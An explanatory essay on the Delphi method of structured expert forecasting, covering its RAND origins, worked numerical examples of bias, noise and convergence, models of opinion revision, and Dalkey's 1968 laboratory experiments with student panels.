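# The Delphi Method: Structured Expert Revision and the Variability of Judgments

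## How the Delphi method works and which variability it is meant to reduce

The Delphi method is a way to get one group judgment from a panel of experts who do not meet. The person or team running the study, called the facilitator, asks every panelist the same questions. The panelists answer separately, and nobody on the panel learns who gave which answer. The facilitator then sends everyone a summary of the answers, usually with some of the reasons for them, and each panelist may revise their answers. Each pass through the questions is called a round. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advised the US Air Force, developed the method in the early 1950s. People now use it in technology forecasting, medicine, education and public policy, mostly for questions with little data.

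Panelists' answers usually move closer together over successive rounds. The value of this convergence has long been disputed. The panelists may be learning from each other, or they may be moving toward a number the facilitator has shown them, in which case they would have moved just as readily toward a wrong one.

### Why ask a panel, and why keep its members apart

Experts with the same credentials often give quite different answers to the same question. Norman Dalkey, one of the RAND researchers who invented the Delphi method, called this the most uncomfortable aspect of opinion from the decision-maker's standpoint in *The Delphi Method* (1969). In *Delphi* (1967), Dalkey had used the same disagreement as a rough test to distinguish knowledge from opinion. If several equally competent people answer a question that is a matter of opinion, their answers will probably diverge. Agreement, however,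 does not establish knowledge, since people can all give the same answer on very little evidence.

Consulting only one adviser hides the disagreement among experts without resolving it. A committee is the more respectable choice, but by the 1960s psychologists had collected a good deal of evidence against committees. Group opinion tends to follow whoever talks most, and Dalkey reported no significant correlation between members' success in swaying the group and their competence in the problem. Much of the discussion serves individual or group interests and does not help answer the question. Members also feel pressure to agree. Olaf Helmer, who developed the method with Dalkey, wrote in *Analysis of the Future* (1967) that people are unwilling to abandon an opinion once they have stated it in public, and he listed this problem alongside the influence of the loudest voice and the bandwagon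 effect of a majority. The online reference Sustainability Methods quotes Dalkey and Helmer as saying that direct confrontation leads experts to form hasty views, defend them, and close their minds to new ones.

### Origins at RAND

*Delphi* (2016), an account of the method and its history, reports that RAND's first work on pooling experts was an in-house project to find the best way to combine the forecasts of horse-racing handicappers. Handicappers were suitable because they publish predictions every day that can be checked against race results within 24 hours. These early studies dealt mainly with the statistics of combining separate opinions. Dalkey recalled that they showed that a forecast's precision and the forecaster's background knowledge both had some effect on success, but that averaging over a group largely removed both effects.

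Dalkey dated the method's new feature, several rounds with feedback in between, to 1953. *Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, an article on the German technology site heise online, dates the report on the first such study to November 1951. The report stayed secret for about ten years, and the method did not appear in the scientific press until Dalkey and Helmer's *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (1963). They described the method's purpose as getting the most reliable consensus of opinion from a group of experts.

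A 1964 exercise in long-range forecasting by Theodore Gordon and Helmer made the method popular. In it, six panels made judgments on more than 200 items about the next 25 to 50 years. Dalkey guessed, crudely by his own account, that well over a hundred Delphi studies were finished or in progress by 1969. He never liked the name because he thought the procedure had little in common with an oracle.

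### Three features and the faults they answer

Dalkey identified three defining features of the method: anonymous response, iteration with controlled feedback, and a statistical group response. He intended each to counter a fault of committees.

Anonymity reduces the influence of dominant individuals. Panelists answer by questionnaire, or nowadays on a website, so they read an argument without knowing its author's rank or hearing how loudly the author would make it. Anonymity also lets panelists change their answers without anyone noticing, which addresses Helmer's point about public commitment.

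Controlled feedback reduces irrelevant talk. Panelists communicate only through the facilitator, who summarises the last round and sends them the summary. Dalkey called the irrelevant talk "noise", a word that writers on judgment now use for something else (discussed below). However, a facilitator who summarises carelessly, or with a preferred answer in mind, can bias the whole panel, and the panelists have no other way to detect this.

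Dalkey used the term "statistical group response" for a panel verdict produced by a fixed calculation on the last round's answers. Every answer counts, and members do not have to sign a common statement. Their answers may still differ considerably at the end, which Dalkey regarded as the normal outcome. He proposed the statistical response as the remedy for pressure to conform.

Allowing panelists to disagree with the majority only partly relieves the pressure to conform, because the feedback still shows them exactly where the majority stands. In the early RAND studies, panelists whose answers stood apart were also asked to explain them.

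### A study from start to finish

*Delphi Process*, a RAND paper (Brown, 1968), follows the question of what the world's population would be in 2000 through four rounds. The question is slightly simplified from one in Gordon and Helmer's forecasting exercise.

The facilitator first chooses the panel, in this case specialists in demography, sociology and population growth. Brown called this an intricate problem even when the field is clear, because expertise could mean standing among peers, years of experience, access to information or a person's own estimate of their competence. RAND also used self-ratings within its studies, asking panelists to grade their competence on every question from 1 to 4, with 1 for the questions they knew best. Dalkey found no significant correlation between these ratings and individual performance on questions with checkable answers, although subgroups of the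 more confident panelists did slightly better than whole panels.

Then the facilitator writes the questions. Numerical questions suit the method best because the answers are easy to summarise and panelists can easily see how far their own answer is from the others. If nobody yet knows what to ask, panelists can suggest items in the first round. In a study that Brown describes, the engineering company TRW had 27 of its technologists list technical events likely to occur within 20 years, compiled the lists, and mailed the result back for editing.

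In round one, the panelists give their estimates. Many facilitators ask for a rationale, the panelist's written reason for an answer, along with the first answer, while Brown's facilitator waited until round two. Asking early helps ensure that the reasons are the panelist's own rather than a defence prepared after seeing the group's answers.

The summary returned to panelists normally includes the median and the interquartile range. Suppose eleven panelists estimate how many years a technology will take to arrive, and they answer 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10, 12, 15, 20 and 60. The median is the middle answer, 9. The interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the answers, runs from 5 to 15. If the last panelist changes 60 to 600, neither figure changes, but the average jumps from about 14 to about 63. This robustness matters because first answers can vary widely. In Dalkey's 1968 experiments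 with students, estimates of the same quantity often differed by a factor of ten thousand.

Panelists receive the reasons behind the estimates as well as the figures. Brown's panelists who expected a small population in 2000 had cited better birth control, rising prosperity, welfare and education in developing countries, and deaths from war and disease. Those who expected a large one had cited medical advances, resistance to birth control, better farming and a world government that would distribute food and shelter efficiently. In round three, the panelists criticised these reasons and named the ones they found unconvincing. In round four, they saw the counter-arguments and gave a final estimate.

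How much pressure the Delphi method puts on panelists depends on which of them have to explain their answers. Helmer describes a panel on automation that estimated the year in which a machine would understand standard IQ tests and score above 150. The first answers ran as late as 2100. The facilitators returned the median and interquartile range, and any panelist whose second answer fell outside that range had to explain why they expected the machine so much earlier or later than the majority did. In the third round, those still outside the range had to say why the opposing arguments had not persuaded them. The final median was 1990, much earlier than the first, with an interquartile range from 1985 to 2000.

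Helmer thought that requiring explanations from panelists outside the middle half of the estimates worked as a filter. Those without strong convictions moved toward the median, while those who believed they had a good argument kept their estimates and defended them. But panelists inside the middle half don't have to explain their estimates, however poor their reasons, and moving inside is the easiest way for the others to avoid the extra work. Helmer explained the convergence by saying that convincing arguments had "presumably" influenced the answers. *The Delphi method*, from OTexts' forecasting textbook, describes a milder version in which the facilitator may direct the panel's attention to the outlying answers and the reasons for them. This gives unusual arguments a hearing without requiring extra work from the panelists who made them.

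*Disciplinary trends in the use of the Delphi method*, a survey of the published literature, gives three rules for ending the rounds: stop when the panel reaches consensus, when the answers become stable, or after a number of rounds fixed in advance. Consensus means agreement above a threshold that the study sets, and these thresholds vary. Stability means that answers hardly change between rounds, whether or not the panelists agree. The choice of rule matters when a panel is divided. Helmer saw a few panels split into two camps around different values, perhaps because the camps relied on different data or read the same data differently. A facilitator who stops at stability can report both camps, while one who continues until there is consensus may wear one of them down.

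The final step is to aggregate the experts' last answers, usually by taking the median. The median is always at least as close to the truth as half of the individual answers are, a modest guarantee that Dalkey called a near-tautology. A decision-maker who cannot tell the experts apart therefore does no worse, on this measure, by taking the median than by picking one expert at random. The same guarantee holds for a statistical group, a set of people whose independent answers are combined without any exchange between them. Because a statistical group needs only one questionnaire, the later rounds of a Delphi study are worthwhile only if they improve on its result.

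### The bombing-requirements study

In its first full application of the method, RAND asked seven experts a question whose answer no one could check. The panel had four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. They had to take the part of a Soviet planner, choose the best set of American industrial targets, and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut US munitions output by a set amount. Mukherjee (2017), in *Making a risky decision without data to guide you*, reports that output was to fall to one quarter of its current level and that each bomb was 20 kilotons, roughly the size of those dropped on Japan.

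The experts answered five questionnaires at intervals of about a week. Brown reports that the facilitators interviewed each expert after the first questionnaire, asking for the reasoning behind the estimate and a breakdown by industry, and again after the third to clear up ambiguities. They also supplied data, which according to Mukherjee included production figures, budgets and the locations of targets. This exchange was far more intensive than simply mailing the experts a median. It also makes the result harder to interpret, because any facts that reached the panel after its first answers could have narrowed the estimates without the experts learning anything from each other.

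heise online and Mukherjee both give the first estimates as anything from 50 to 5,000 bombs, and the last ones as 167 to 360. Brown, a RAND researcher writing in the 1960s, gives ratios: the largest answer was about 100 times the smallest at the start and about 3 times at the end. The opening figures agree. The closing ones do not quite, since 360 is only a little more than twice 167. Such a gap could arise if one account used the experts' answers as given and another used adjusted figures, but none of the three explains it. What all of them support is a fall from a hundredfold range to one of two- or threefold.

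The median moved far less, from 200 in the first round to 276 in the fifth, according to Mukherjee. A facilitator who had stopped after the first questionnaire and reported its median would have given a number inside the final range. No one knows whether 276 was a better answer than 200.

Brown also mentions that the experts chose quite different targets, a detail the popular retellings leave out. Only the steel industry appeared on every list. The seven experts thus ended up with similar estimates of the number of bombs despite having different ideas about what to bomb. Their different plans may have needed similar numbers. Or the number may have been the easiest thing to agree on, since a panelist can shift an estimate from 1,000 to 350 without rethinking which factories matter.

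### Variants

The term "modified Delphi" is used loosely. Most often it means that the facilitators draw up the first list of items themselves, from published research or interviews, instead of having the panel propose them as in older studies. Some studies use the term for a Delphi with a meeting added between rounds. Readers can learn little from the term alone about what the panelists saw, so it helps to check each study's methods.

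Real-time Delphi has no rounds. Panelists work on a website that updates the summary as answers come in, and they can return and revise their answers until the study closes. Brown foresaw something similar in 1968, expecting that experts would one day sit at consoles connected to a computer that calculated the group response and sent it back. The Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers, used the format in 2026 for a panel on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. The format is quick and suits people in different time zones. Its weakness is that the website may show panelists the running median before they first answer. Those panelists then never give an independent estimate, and the facilitator has no clean baseline for measuring the effect of the feedback.

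Other versions let participants talk. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967), written by the same Olaf Helmer under his fuller surname, already allowed for simplified Delphi procedures in face-to-face discussion. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein recommend a short form for ordinary meetings, which they call estimate-talk-estimate. Members first write down their estimates in silence, then explain and defend them aloud, and finally make new ones. The group's answer is the average of the second estimates. This method keeps the independent start and the calculated result but gives up anonymity, so a dominant talker can again sway the others during the discussion. It still differs from an interacting group, whose members discuss a question freely from the outset and settle on an answer together.

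### Spread, bias and accuracy

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein use "noise" for unwanted variability in judgments that ought to be the same. If two equally qualified doctors reach different diagnoses from the same scan, an observer can detect the noise without knowing what is wrong with the patient. Bias is the error that judgments share, which makes their average miss the truth. For numerical answers, the average squared error equals the square of the bias plus the square of the noise, where noise is measured as the standard deviation of the judgments.

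In an invented example, the true answer is 400 and three panelists estimate 100, 200 and 300. Their average is 200, so the bias is 200 and its square is 40,000. Adding the variance of about 6,700 gives an average squared error of about 46,700 for the panelists. If feedback then draws all three to 200, the within-panel spread (how far apart the estimates of one panel's members are) falls to zero, and the panelists' average squared error falls to 40,000. The panel's answer is still 200, so its own error has not changed.

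A report that panelists became more accurate between rounds therefore needs closer examination. Dalkey noted that much of the improvement in individual scores came from people far from the median moving toward it. Anyone who will use only the median needs to know whether the median itself got closer to the truth.

A second panel, as well qualified as the first, might begin at 500, 600 and 700 and settle on 600. Both panels would then be unanimous, but the second panel's answer would be three times the first's. This gap is between-panel variability, the distance between the final answers of separate but comparable panels, and neither panel could detect it from its own answers alone. The two answers, 200 and 600, happen to average 400, the true value. The error that looked like bias within each panel was therefore noise across the two, and the feedback did not remove any of it.

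Dalkey wrote that replacing many opinions with one is of little interest if another group of equally competent experts would come up with something very different. He compared agreement between groups to reproducibility in a laboratory. Pooling by itself improves this agreement. When Dalkey drew pairs of groups at random from his stock of student answers, the medians of larger groups agreed better than those of smaller ones. But that result depends heavily on the random draw, and Dalkey admitted that small advisory groups in practice are probably never a random selection from all the available experts. Two ministries that each invite people they already know may get different answers, even if each panel is unanimous.

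Either kind of agreement can exist without accuracy. The automation panel's forecasts of when a high-IQ machine would exist had a fairly narrow interquartile range, from 1985 to 2000, but no such machine existed by the end of 2000.

### What could bring the answers together

Convergence, a fall in within-panel spread from one round to the next, is the method's most dependable effect. Dalkey (1968) reported in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that in most of the early RAND exercises, a wide first-round spread shrank with every round. Dalkey thought that panelists were clearly rethinking the problem, picking up information from the feedback, and giving way to social pressure, but could not say how much each contributed to the convergence.

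The last of these is conformity, which means moving toward the majority because it is the majority and not because of its reasons. Anonymity weakens conformity because no colleague is watching, but a panelist may still feel uneasy about being the only one to say 5,000. Dalkey's list doesn't include anchoring, which psychologists studied mostly in the decades that followed. Anchoring occurs when a number people have already seen shifts their later estimates toward it, regardless of its value as evidence. This can happen without a majority, even when the number comes from a random source, so a median printed at the top of a questionnaire could certainly have the same effect.

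Moving toward the median can also be sensible. A panelist who estimated 5,000 and learns that six competent colleagues estimated 1,000 or less has reason to reconsider, even if none of them gives a reason, because they probably know something the panelist doesn't or the panelist has made a mistake. To an observer, this looks the same as anchoring or conformity, since the estimate falls in each case. The difference shows when the median is wrong, or when a facilitator reports a false one. A panelist who weighs the feedback against strong knowledge of their own should then keep their estimate, while one who is merely following the number will move toward it.

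## What theory predicts when experts revise toward the group

When a panelist moves toward the group's answer, their own error changes and the panel's error may change too, possibly in the opposite direction. For numerical answers, simple arithmetic connects the two errors, and much of what theory can predict about a Delphi panel follows from it.

### The error identity

Suppose five panelists answer 40, 60, 80, 120 and 200, and the true answer is 80. Their errors are −40, −20, 0, 40 and 120, and the average of the squared errors is 3,600. The mean of the answers is 100, so the panel misses by 20, which squares to 400. The variance of the answers, meaning their average squared distance from their own mean, is 3,200. The three figures fit together, 3,600 = 400 + 3,200, and they do so for any set of answers:

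average squared individual error = squared error of the group mean + variance of the answers

This follows from splitting each panelist's error into two parts, the panelist's difference from the mean and the mean's difference from the truth. Squaring the errors and averaging them gives the two terms on the right and a cross term, which is zero because the differences from the mean sum to zero. This is the equation for bias and noise applied to a single panel's answers. It holds whatever the panelists know and however they reached their answers.

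Now the facilitator reports the mean, and everyone moves halfway toward it. The answers become 70, 80, 90, 110 and 150, and the average squared error falls to 1,200, the sum of the mean's squared error (400) and the variance (800). The average panelist is much closer to the truth. Four of the five have improved, while the fifth had the right answer and moved away from it. The whole gain came from the fall in variance. The panel's mean is still 100, so the facilitator would have reported the same number by averaging the first answers.

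The median became less accurate, moving from 80, which was exactly right, to 90. If the facilitator had reported the median instead and everyone had moved halfway toward it, the answers would be 60, 70, 80, 100 and 140. The median would have stayed at 80 and the mean would have improved from 100 to 90. The same panelists, equally willing to move, can therefore appear to have improved the panel's answer, worsened it or left it unchanged, depending on which summary they saw and which one the facilitator reports at the end. Dalkey pointed out in 1969 that movement toward the median cannot shift the median unless someone crosses it.

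Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, restated the identity in terms of changes, so that the change in average individual error equals the change in the group's error plus the change in variance. When variance falls, the average individual error therefore falls more, or rises less, than the group's error. Variance fell in 90% of the 2,236 trials they gathered from six earlier papers on group estimation. People who revised after exchanging estimates on an equal footing were likely to improve even in groups whose mean got worse.

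### Who has to stand firm

If everyone moves the same fraction of the way to the mean, the mean stays where it is. It changes only when some panelists move a larger fraction than others. Suppose the panelists at 60 and 80 keep their estimates and the other three move halfway. The mean falls from 100 to 94, closer to the true value. If instead only the panelist at 200 keeps their estimate and the other four move halfway, the mean rises to 110 and its squared error rises from 400 to 900. Even then, the average squared individual error falls from 3,600 to 3,100.

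Panelists gain influence by moving less toward the mean than the panel does on average. If a panelist moves a fraction *a* of the way to the mean, and the panel's average fraction is *A*, that panelist's first answer has a weight of (1 − *a* + *A*)/*n* in the new mean of *n* answers. When the panelist at 200 holds out and the other four move halfway, the holdout's first answer counts for 28% of the new mean and each of the others for 18%, compared with 20% each before. Panelists who see only numbers have no other way to gain influence. Pilgrim and Becker make the same observation about experiments in which people see only each other's numbers.

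The mean moves toward the truth if the panelists on the truth's side of it move less in total than those on the other side. Writers on the subject usually say that the better informed must move less, but this is not strictly necessary. In the example, if only the panelist at 40 keeps the same estimate and the rest move halfway, the mean again falls to 94, although 40 is just as wrong as 120. That improvement is luck, because the panelist who didn't move happened to be wrong in a helpful direction. To improve its answers over many questions, a panel needs its more accurate members to tend to move less.

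Dalkey built a small model on that connection. He divided each panel into holdouts, who keep their first answer, and swingers, who change it. He assumed that the holdouts are more accurate than the whole panel in round one and that the swingers move toward the panel's mean. Suppose two holdouts answer 60 and 80, averaging 70, and three swingers average 120, so the panel averages 100. If the swingers move halfway to the panel's mean, their average drops to 110 and the panel's to 94. The panel's mean always lies between the means of the two subgroups, so when the swingers move toward it, it moves toward the holdouts' mean. Since the holdouts' mean is closer to the truth than the panel's starting point, every point between the two is also closer, and the panel improves even if nobody knows who is right. Dalkey considered the model incomplete because his student panels improved somewhat more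 than it predicted. He added a weak "pull of the true" to the much stronger pull of the median, but could not explain how the true answer exerted it.

Theory gives a reason to expect well-informed panelists to stay close to their own answers. According to Pilgrim and Becker, a panelist who wants to minimize expected error should give their own answer a weight equal to the group's error variance divided by the sum of the group's and their own. If a panelist's errors have a standard deviation of 5 and the group mean's errors have one of 10, the best weight is 100/(25 + 100), or 80%, so the panelist should move a fifth of the way toward the group mean. This cuts the standard deviation of their error from 5 to about 4.5, while moving halfway raises it to about 5.6.

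Pilgrim and Becker conclude that even an expert should always give the group some weight, but their formula assumes that the expert's error and the group's are independent. If the two errors have a correlation of 0.5 in this example, the best weight on the panelist's own answer rises to 100%.

The evidence that real people follow this rule is mixed. In the yes-or-no experiment described in *The Crowd Classification Problem* (2021), 21% of people who began with the wrong answer changed it after seeing what others had said, compared with 13% of those who began with the right one. *Experimental evidence for structured information–sharing networks reducing medical errors* reports that less accurate clinicians also made larger revisions. Older work on Delphi panels is less encouraging. Linstone and Turoff's 1975 handbook of the method contains a study in which Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer found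 only a modest tendency for less confident panelists to move further. In another, Mulgrave and Ducanis found that dogmatic panelists changed their answers more than open-minded ones, perhaps because they treated the median as an authority.

The connection between accuracy and firmness is most likely to fail on questions that people answer confidently and wrongly. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, a report on experiments with a version of Delphi, calls these questions tricky rather than difficult and traces much of the variation in final accuracy to them. Most of the learning came from participants who had said they were undecided. On a tricky question, the holdouts are the people who are sure of the wrong answer, so Dalkey's mechanism pulls the group away from the right one. Dalkey suspected that some questions are so hard that a typical expert would do worse than a coin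 toss.

On yes-or-no questions, a large enough wrong majority can also outweigh the tendency of wrong individuals to switch more readily than right ones. In *The Crowd Classification Problem*, that tendency held overall, but 81% of the groups that began with a wrong majority and whose vote changed at all became less accurate.

Pilgrim and Becker combine these tendencies in one account, calling the greater influence of accurate people "calibration" and that of people near the average "herding". A group's error grows when herding outweighs calibration and usually shrinks when the reverse is true. Too much calibration can also do harm, because a group that relies entirely on its best member loses the benefit of averaging. Helmer's practice of requiring only outlying panelists to justify their answers probably encourages herding.

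### DeGroot's model of repeated revision

A Delphi study may run for several rounds, and the statistician Morris DeGroot published the standard model of repeated revision in 1974. In each round, every member of a group adopts a weighted average of all the members' last answers, including their own:

new answer of member *i* = *w*(*i*,1) × last answer of member 1 + … + *w*(*i*,*n*) × last answer of member *n*

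The weight *w*(*i*,*j*) measures how much member *i* trusts member *j*. Each member's weights add up to 1 and never change. The five panelists who move halfway to the mean fit this rule. Each gives their own last answer a weight of 0.6 (0.5 directly and 0.1 through the mean) and each of the other four answers a weight of 0.1.

In *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Golub and Jackson (2010) set out when a group whose members repeatedly average one another's answers reaches consensus. It does so if every member is influenced by every other, directly or through intermediaries, and the answers cannot cycle. Two people who each adopt the other's last answer, for example, will swap answers forever. In a connected group, one member who always gives some weight to their own answer is enough to prevent cycling. A panel that sees its mean after each round meets both conditions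 if all its members keep moving part of the way toward that mean.

When every panelist moves halfway toward the group in each round, the panel approaches consensus, and the variance in the example falls from 3,200 to 800, then 200, then 50. In the third round the answers range from 85 to 125. That range excludes the true value, which one panelist gave exactly in round one.

The group settles on a weighted average of the first answers, and the weights depend entirely on who listens to whom. When panelists see the group mean, each one's final weight is inversely proportional to the fraction of the way they move toward it each round. Someone who moves a tenth of the way ends up with five times the weight of someone who moves half. If the panelist at 200 never moves and the rest keep moving halfway, everyone ends at 200. If the panelists at 60 and 80 never move, the other three settle at 70,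 and the panel reaches stability without consensus. These calculations don't use the true answer, so changing it from 80 to 800 would leave every round the same.

Golub and Jackson also showed that, when each member starts with an independent answer that is right on average, a growing group of this kind converges on the truth if and only if the weight of its most influential member shrinks toward zero. How quickly the members agree is unrelated to whether they are right. In *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) found experimental results compatible with this. Groups in which a few central people dominated were more likely to increase in error, while decentralised ones improved. This supports Delphi's anonymous summary, which counts every panelist equally at the start.

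Real panelists depart from DeGroot's model. Their trust can change between rounds, and most facilitators report a median, to which DeGroot's averaging does not strictly apply. Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015), in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, found that people combine their own estimate with other people's as a weighted geometric mean, which is equivalent to averaging the logarithms. This suits quantities that people judge by ratio, as Dalkey's students seemed to do, and DeGroot's rule works just as well on logarithms. A more serious problem is the model's assumption that panelists never allow for repetition. A panelist who follows the rule treats the summary from round two as new evidence, even if it only averages the round-one answers again.

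### Errors that panelists share

Golub and Jackson's result depends on independent errors, as does most of the optimism about averaging. According to Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, the two usual assumptions are that people's errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, and that people are right on average. Anonymity doesn't guarantee either one. Dalkey remarked that panelists who never communicate may still have read the same book the day before. They may also have had the same teachers, or work from the same official statistics.

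Let each panelist's error have a standard deviation of σ, and let the errors of any two panelists have a correlation of ρ. If ρ is 0, one panelist's error gives no clue to another's. If ρ is 1, they all make the same mistake. The variance of the sum of *n* errors contains *n* terms of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of ρσ². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the panel's mean:

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*]

Adding panelists shrinks only the second term. With σ = 10, ρ = 0.3 and ten panelists, the variance is 37, so the standard error of the mean, its typical distance from the truth, is about 6.1. With ten independent panelists it would be 3.2. With a hundred correlated panelists it is still about 5.5, and adding any number more would barely lower it. The mean of the ten correlated panelists is less accurate than the mean of three independent experts.

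A facilitator cannot detect an error that everyone shares from the answers, because it moves them all together and adds nothing to the spread within the panel. In this example, the first-round answers would typically have a standard deviation of about 8.4. Someone who assumed the panelists were independent would divide by the square root of ten and report a standard error of 2.6, less than half the real one.

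Feedback widens the gap between the calculated standard error and the real one. If everyone moves halfway to the mean, the spread halves to about 4.2 and the same calculation gives 1.3, but the mean and its real standard error of 6.1 are unchanged. The correlation between the panelists' errors has risen from 0.3 to about 0.67, because half of each answer is now the group mean. The final-round spread therefore measures how far the panelists still differ after copying from each other, and a client who reads it as a margin of error will be far too confident. Dalkey saw signs of this in his own data, where the error was larger relative to the spread after feedback than before it, and wrote that "too much convergence" had occurred.

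Even the first-round spread can leave out a good deal of uncertainty, because a single estimate doesn't show how unsure each person is. In two of his experiments, Dalkey asked students for a low, a middle and a high estimate instead of a single number. When he combined these into one distribution for the group, its standard deviation was on average three times that of the single-number answers.

### Pooling information or counting it twice

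The argument for revision is that panelists know different things. Suppose one of ten panelists knows that a factory closed last year. Averaging the first answers gives that fact only a tenth of the weight it would have if everyone knew it. The argument against revision is that panelists also share information, which their average can overweight. Suppose all ten have read a report that puts a quantity at 120, and each also has one private clue that is as reliable as the report. The clues average 80, the true value. Each panelist averages the report and their own clue, so the panel's mean is 100. Weighing all eleven sources equally would give about 84. The panel's mean is higher because it gives the report half the weight, and feeding back 100 only makes the panelists more comfortable with that answer.

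*Toward a Theory of Group Estimation* (1975), Dalkey's attempt to give the method a mathematical basis, compares two ways of combining experts' probabilities. The first treats the experts as instruments with random errors and averages their readings, so five experts who each give an event a probability of 2/3 yield a group answer of 2/3. The second treats each opinion as separate evidence. If the five are independent, their probabilities are reliable, and the event had even odds beforehand, the group answer is (2/3)⁵ divided by (2/3)⁵ + (1/3)⁵, which is 32/33.

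If all five formed their opinion from the same book, however, they have only one piece of evidence, and 2/3 is right. Dalkey preferred averaging, the cautious method, because nobody had measured how much experts' judgments depend on each other. The error of the average also can never exceed the members' average error, while the other method can produce an answer much worse than any member's.

Panelists can tell which situation they are in from rationales but not from numbers alone, because ten similar answers look the same whether they rest on ten sources or one. If the ten panelists all cite the report, a careful reader will discount it. If one of them mentions the closed factory, the others can move to that panelist's answer instead of drawing the panelist toward theirs. So if panels pool information, feedback with rationales should work better than feedback without them, mainly on questions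 where the panelists know different things. Where they all know the same things, rationales should add little beyond exposing the overlap.

The number of useful rounds should also depend on whether panelists share only their estimates or their rationales too. If panelists are equally skilled and their errors are independent, the first mean already contains nearly all the information in their estimates. A panelist who understood this would adopt the mean in round two and keep it. When panelists see only numbers, continued convergence in later rounds is a sign that they are double counting, although they can learn a little from seeing the mean shift toward those who held to their estimates. When they also see rationales, later rounds could still bring new facts and objections.

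Experimenters can also compare how much panelists move when they start equally far from the reported median. Those closer to the truth should move less if panelists are weighing the median against what they know. If they are merely drawn to the number, distance from the median should explain all the movement. Experimenters can sharpen the test by reporting a false median, which contains no information to pool.

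Comparing separate panels provides a way to check the effect of revision without knowing the true answer. Panels that find and share the relevant facts should end closer together than they began. If members only move toward their own panel's mean, the distance between panels will stay the same. If a few members dominate, the distance can grow, because the mean of a panel that follows one person varies as much as that person's judgment. In the debates described in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (2017), participants conformed to their group's consensus, but the averages of different groups varied more after the discussion than before it. Comparing panels cannot reveal an error that comes from training common to the whole profession, since every panel will share it.

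## Laboratory experiments with answers that can be checked

An experimenter who knows the right answers can check whether feedback makes panelists more accurate or merely leads them to follow it. This is rarely possible with real Delphi panels, because they mostly work on questions that nobody can settle for years. Experimenters have therefore often used almanac questions, which ask for facts that are in reference books but that hardly anyone knows by heart. They have often put these questions to students, who are easy to recruit. Dalkey and his RAND colleagues ran an extensive series of such experiments in 1968.

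### The RAND experiments of 1968

The panelists were paid students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles. They formed 14 groups of 11 to 30 members and gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 questions in ten experiments. (Elsewhere in his report, Dalkey counts eleven experiments and some 300 questions.) The students had to estimate, for example, how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965 and how many women marines there were at the end of the Second World War. Dalkey wanted questions whose answers the students could not recall but could estimate from other things they knew.

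In a standard session, a group answered 20 questions, saw the median and quartiles (the two ends of the interquartile range) of its answers to each, and answered again. Two rounds probably captured most of the effect, since Dalkey had found in other exercises that panels converged mainly between the first and second rounds. The students received no outside information, so any improvement had to come from what the group already knew.

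Dalkey reported that the median moved closer to the truth on 89 of 220 questions, moved away on 51 and did not change on 80, so 64% of the medians that changed became more accurate. If improvement and deterioration were equally likely, a result this lopsided would occur less than 1% of the time. In each of the eleven groups, the median improved at least as often as it got worse.

The second round helped only a little. It improved the group's answer on 40% of all the questions, and Dalkey called the gain in accuracy less dramatic than the convergence. Groups that began far from the truth moved toward it the most, while groups that began very close tended to move away. Some of the movement away is unavoidable, because any change to an exactly correct median makes it worse. Dalkey suggested that a facilitator who could recognise accurate first-round answers might do better to skip the second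 round for those questions.

### Discussion and second thoughts

Two of the experiments compared feedback with discussion. In one, ten graduate students working at RAND for the summer formed two groups of five. Each group answered ten questions by discussion and ten by questionnaire in four rounds. The discussions were far more orderly than an ordinary committee meeting. Each group had a randomly chosen leader, listed everything its members knew about the question, worked out several ways to estimate the answer, compared them, and tried to agree on a number. The questionnaire median was more accurate on 13 questions and the discussion group's answer on 7. A fair coin comes up heads at least 13 times in 20 about 13% of the time, so this result is weak on its own, as Dalkey acknowledged.

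In the other experiment, 23 students answered 20 questions, saw the usual feedback and answered again. They then discussed the questions in groups of two or three and answered a third time. Feedback improved the median on 8 questions and worsened it on 4, while discussion improved it on 9 and worsened it on 8. But discussion came last, after feedback had already made any easy improvements.

Dalkey also cited a study by Campbell, in which graduate students forecast 16 economic indices. The Delphi groups were more accurate on 13 of them, and groups that could use any method they liked were more accurate on 2. Campbell then had the groups meet to discuss four or five indices each. Discussion made the Delphi groups' answers worse in seven of nine cases and the other groups' answers better in six of nine. Dalkey took this as evidence that discussion usually makes estimates worse. The results may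 instead reflect how accurate the groups were before discussion, since the Delphi groups were already more accurate and the accurate groups in Dalkey's own experiments tended to get worse when they changed their answers.

Students might also improve simply because they think about a question twice. To test this, Dalkey had one group answer again after a day and another after half an hour, both without feedback. Each group then received the usual feedback and answered a third time. The table gives the results, along with those of the discussion experiment and a control group that received feedback in round two.

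| What happened between two answers to the same 20 questions | Median closer to the truth | Unchanged | Further away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback (23 students) | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Discussion, after that feedback | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| A day's wait, no feedback | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| Feedback to the group that had waited a day | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Feedback to the control group | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Half an hour's wait, no feedback | 4 | 9 | 7 |
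| Feedback to the group that had waited half an hour | 9 | 6 | 5 |

Dalkey concluded that rethinking alone brought no improvement and that the same groups definitely improved once they had feedback. This is true of the group that waited half an hour, but the group that waited a day did no better with feedback than without it. Differences of a few questions out of 20 easily arise by chance, and the larger total of 220 questions has no matching total for groups without feedback. The experiments therefore provide stronger evidence that the second round helped than of why it helped.

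### What made panelists move

Dalkey's data make it possible to compare students who started equally far from the median but at different distances from the truth.

Distance from the median had by far the stronger effect. A student's chance of changing an answer rose almost in proportion to the answer's distance from the median, up to about twice the distance between the median and the quartile, and became erratic beyond that point. More students moved exactly to the nearest quartile than Dalkey would have expected from a general drift toward the median, probably because they were aiming at the numbers on the feedback sheet.

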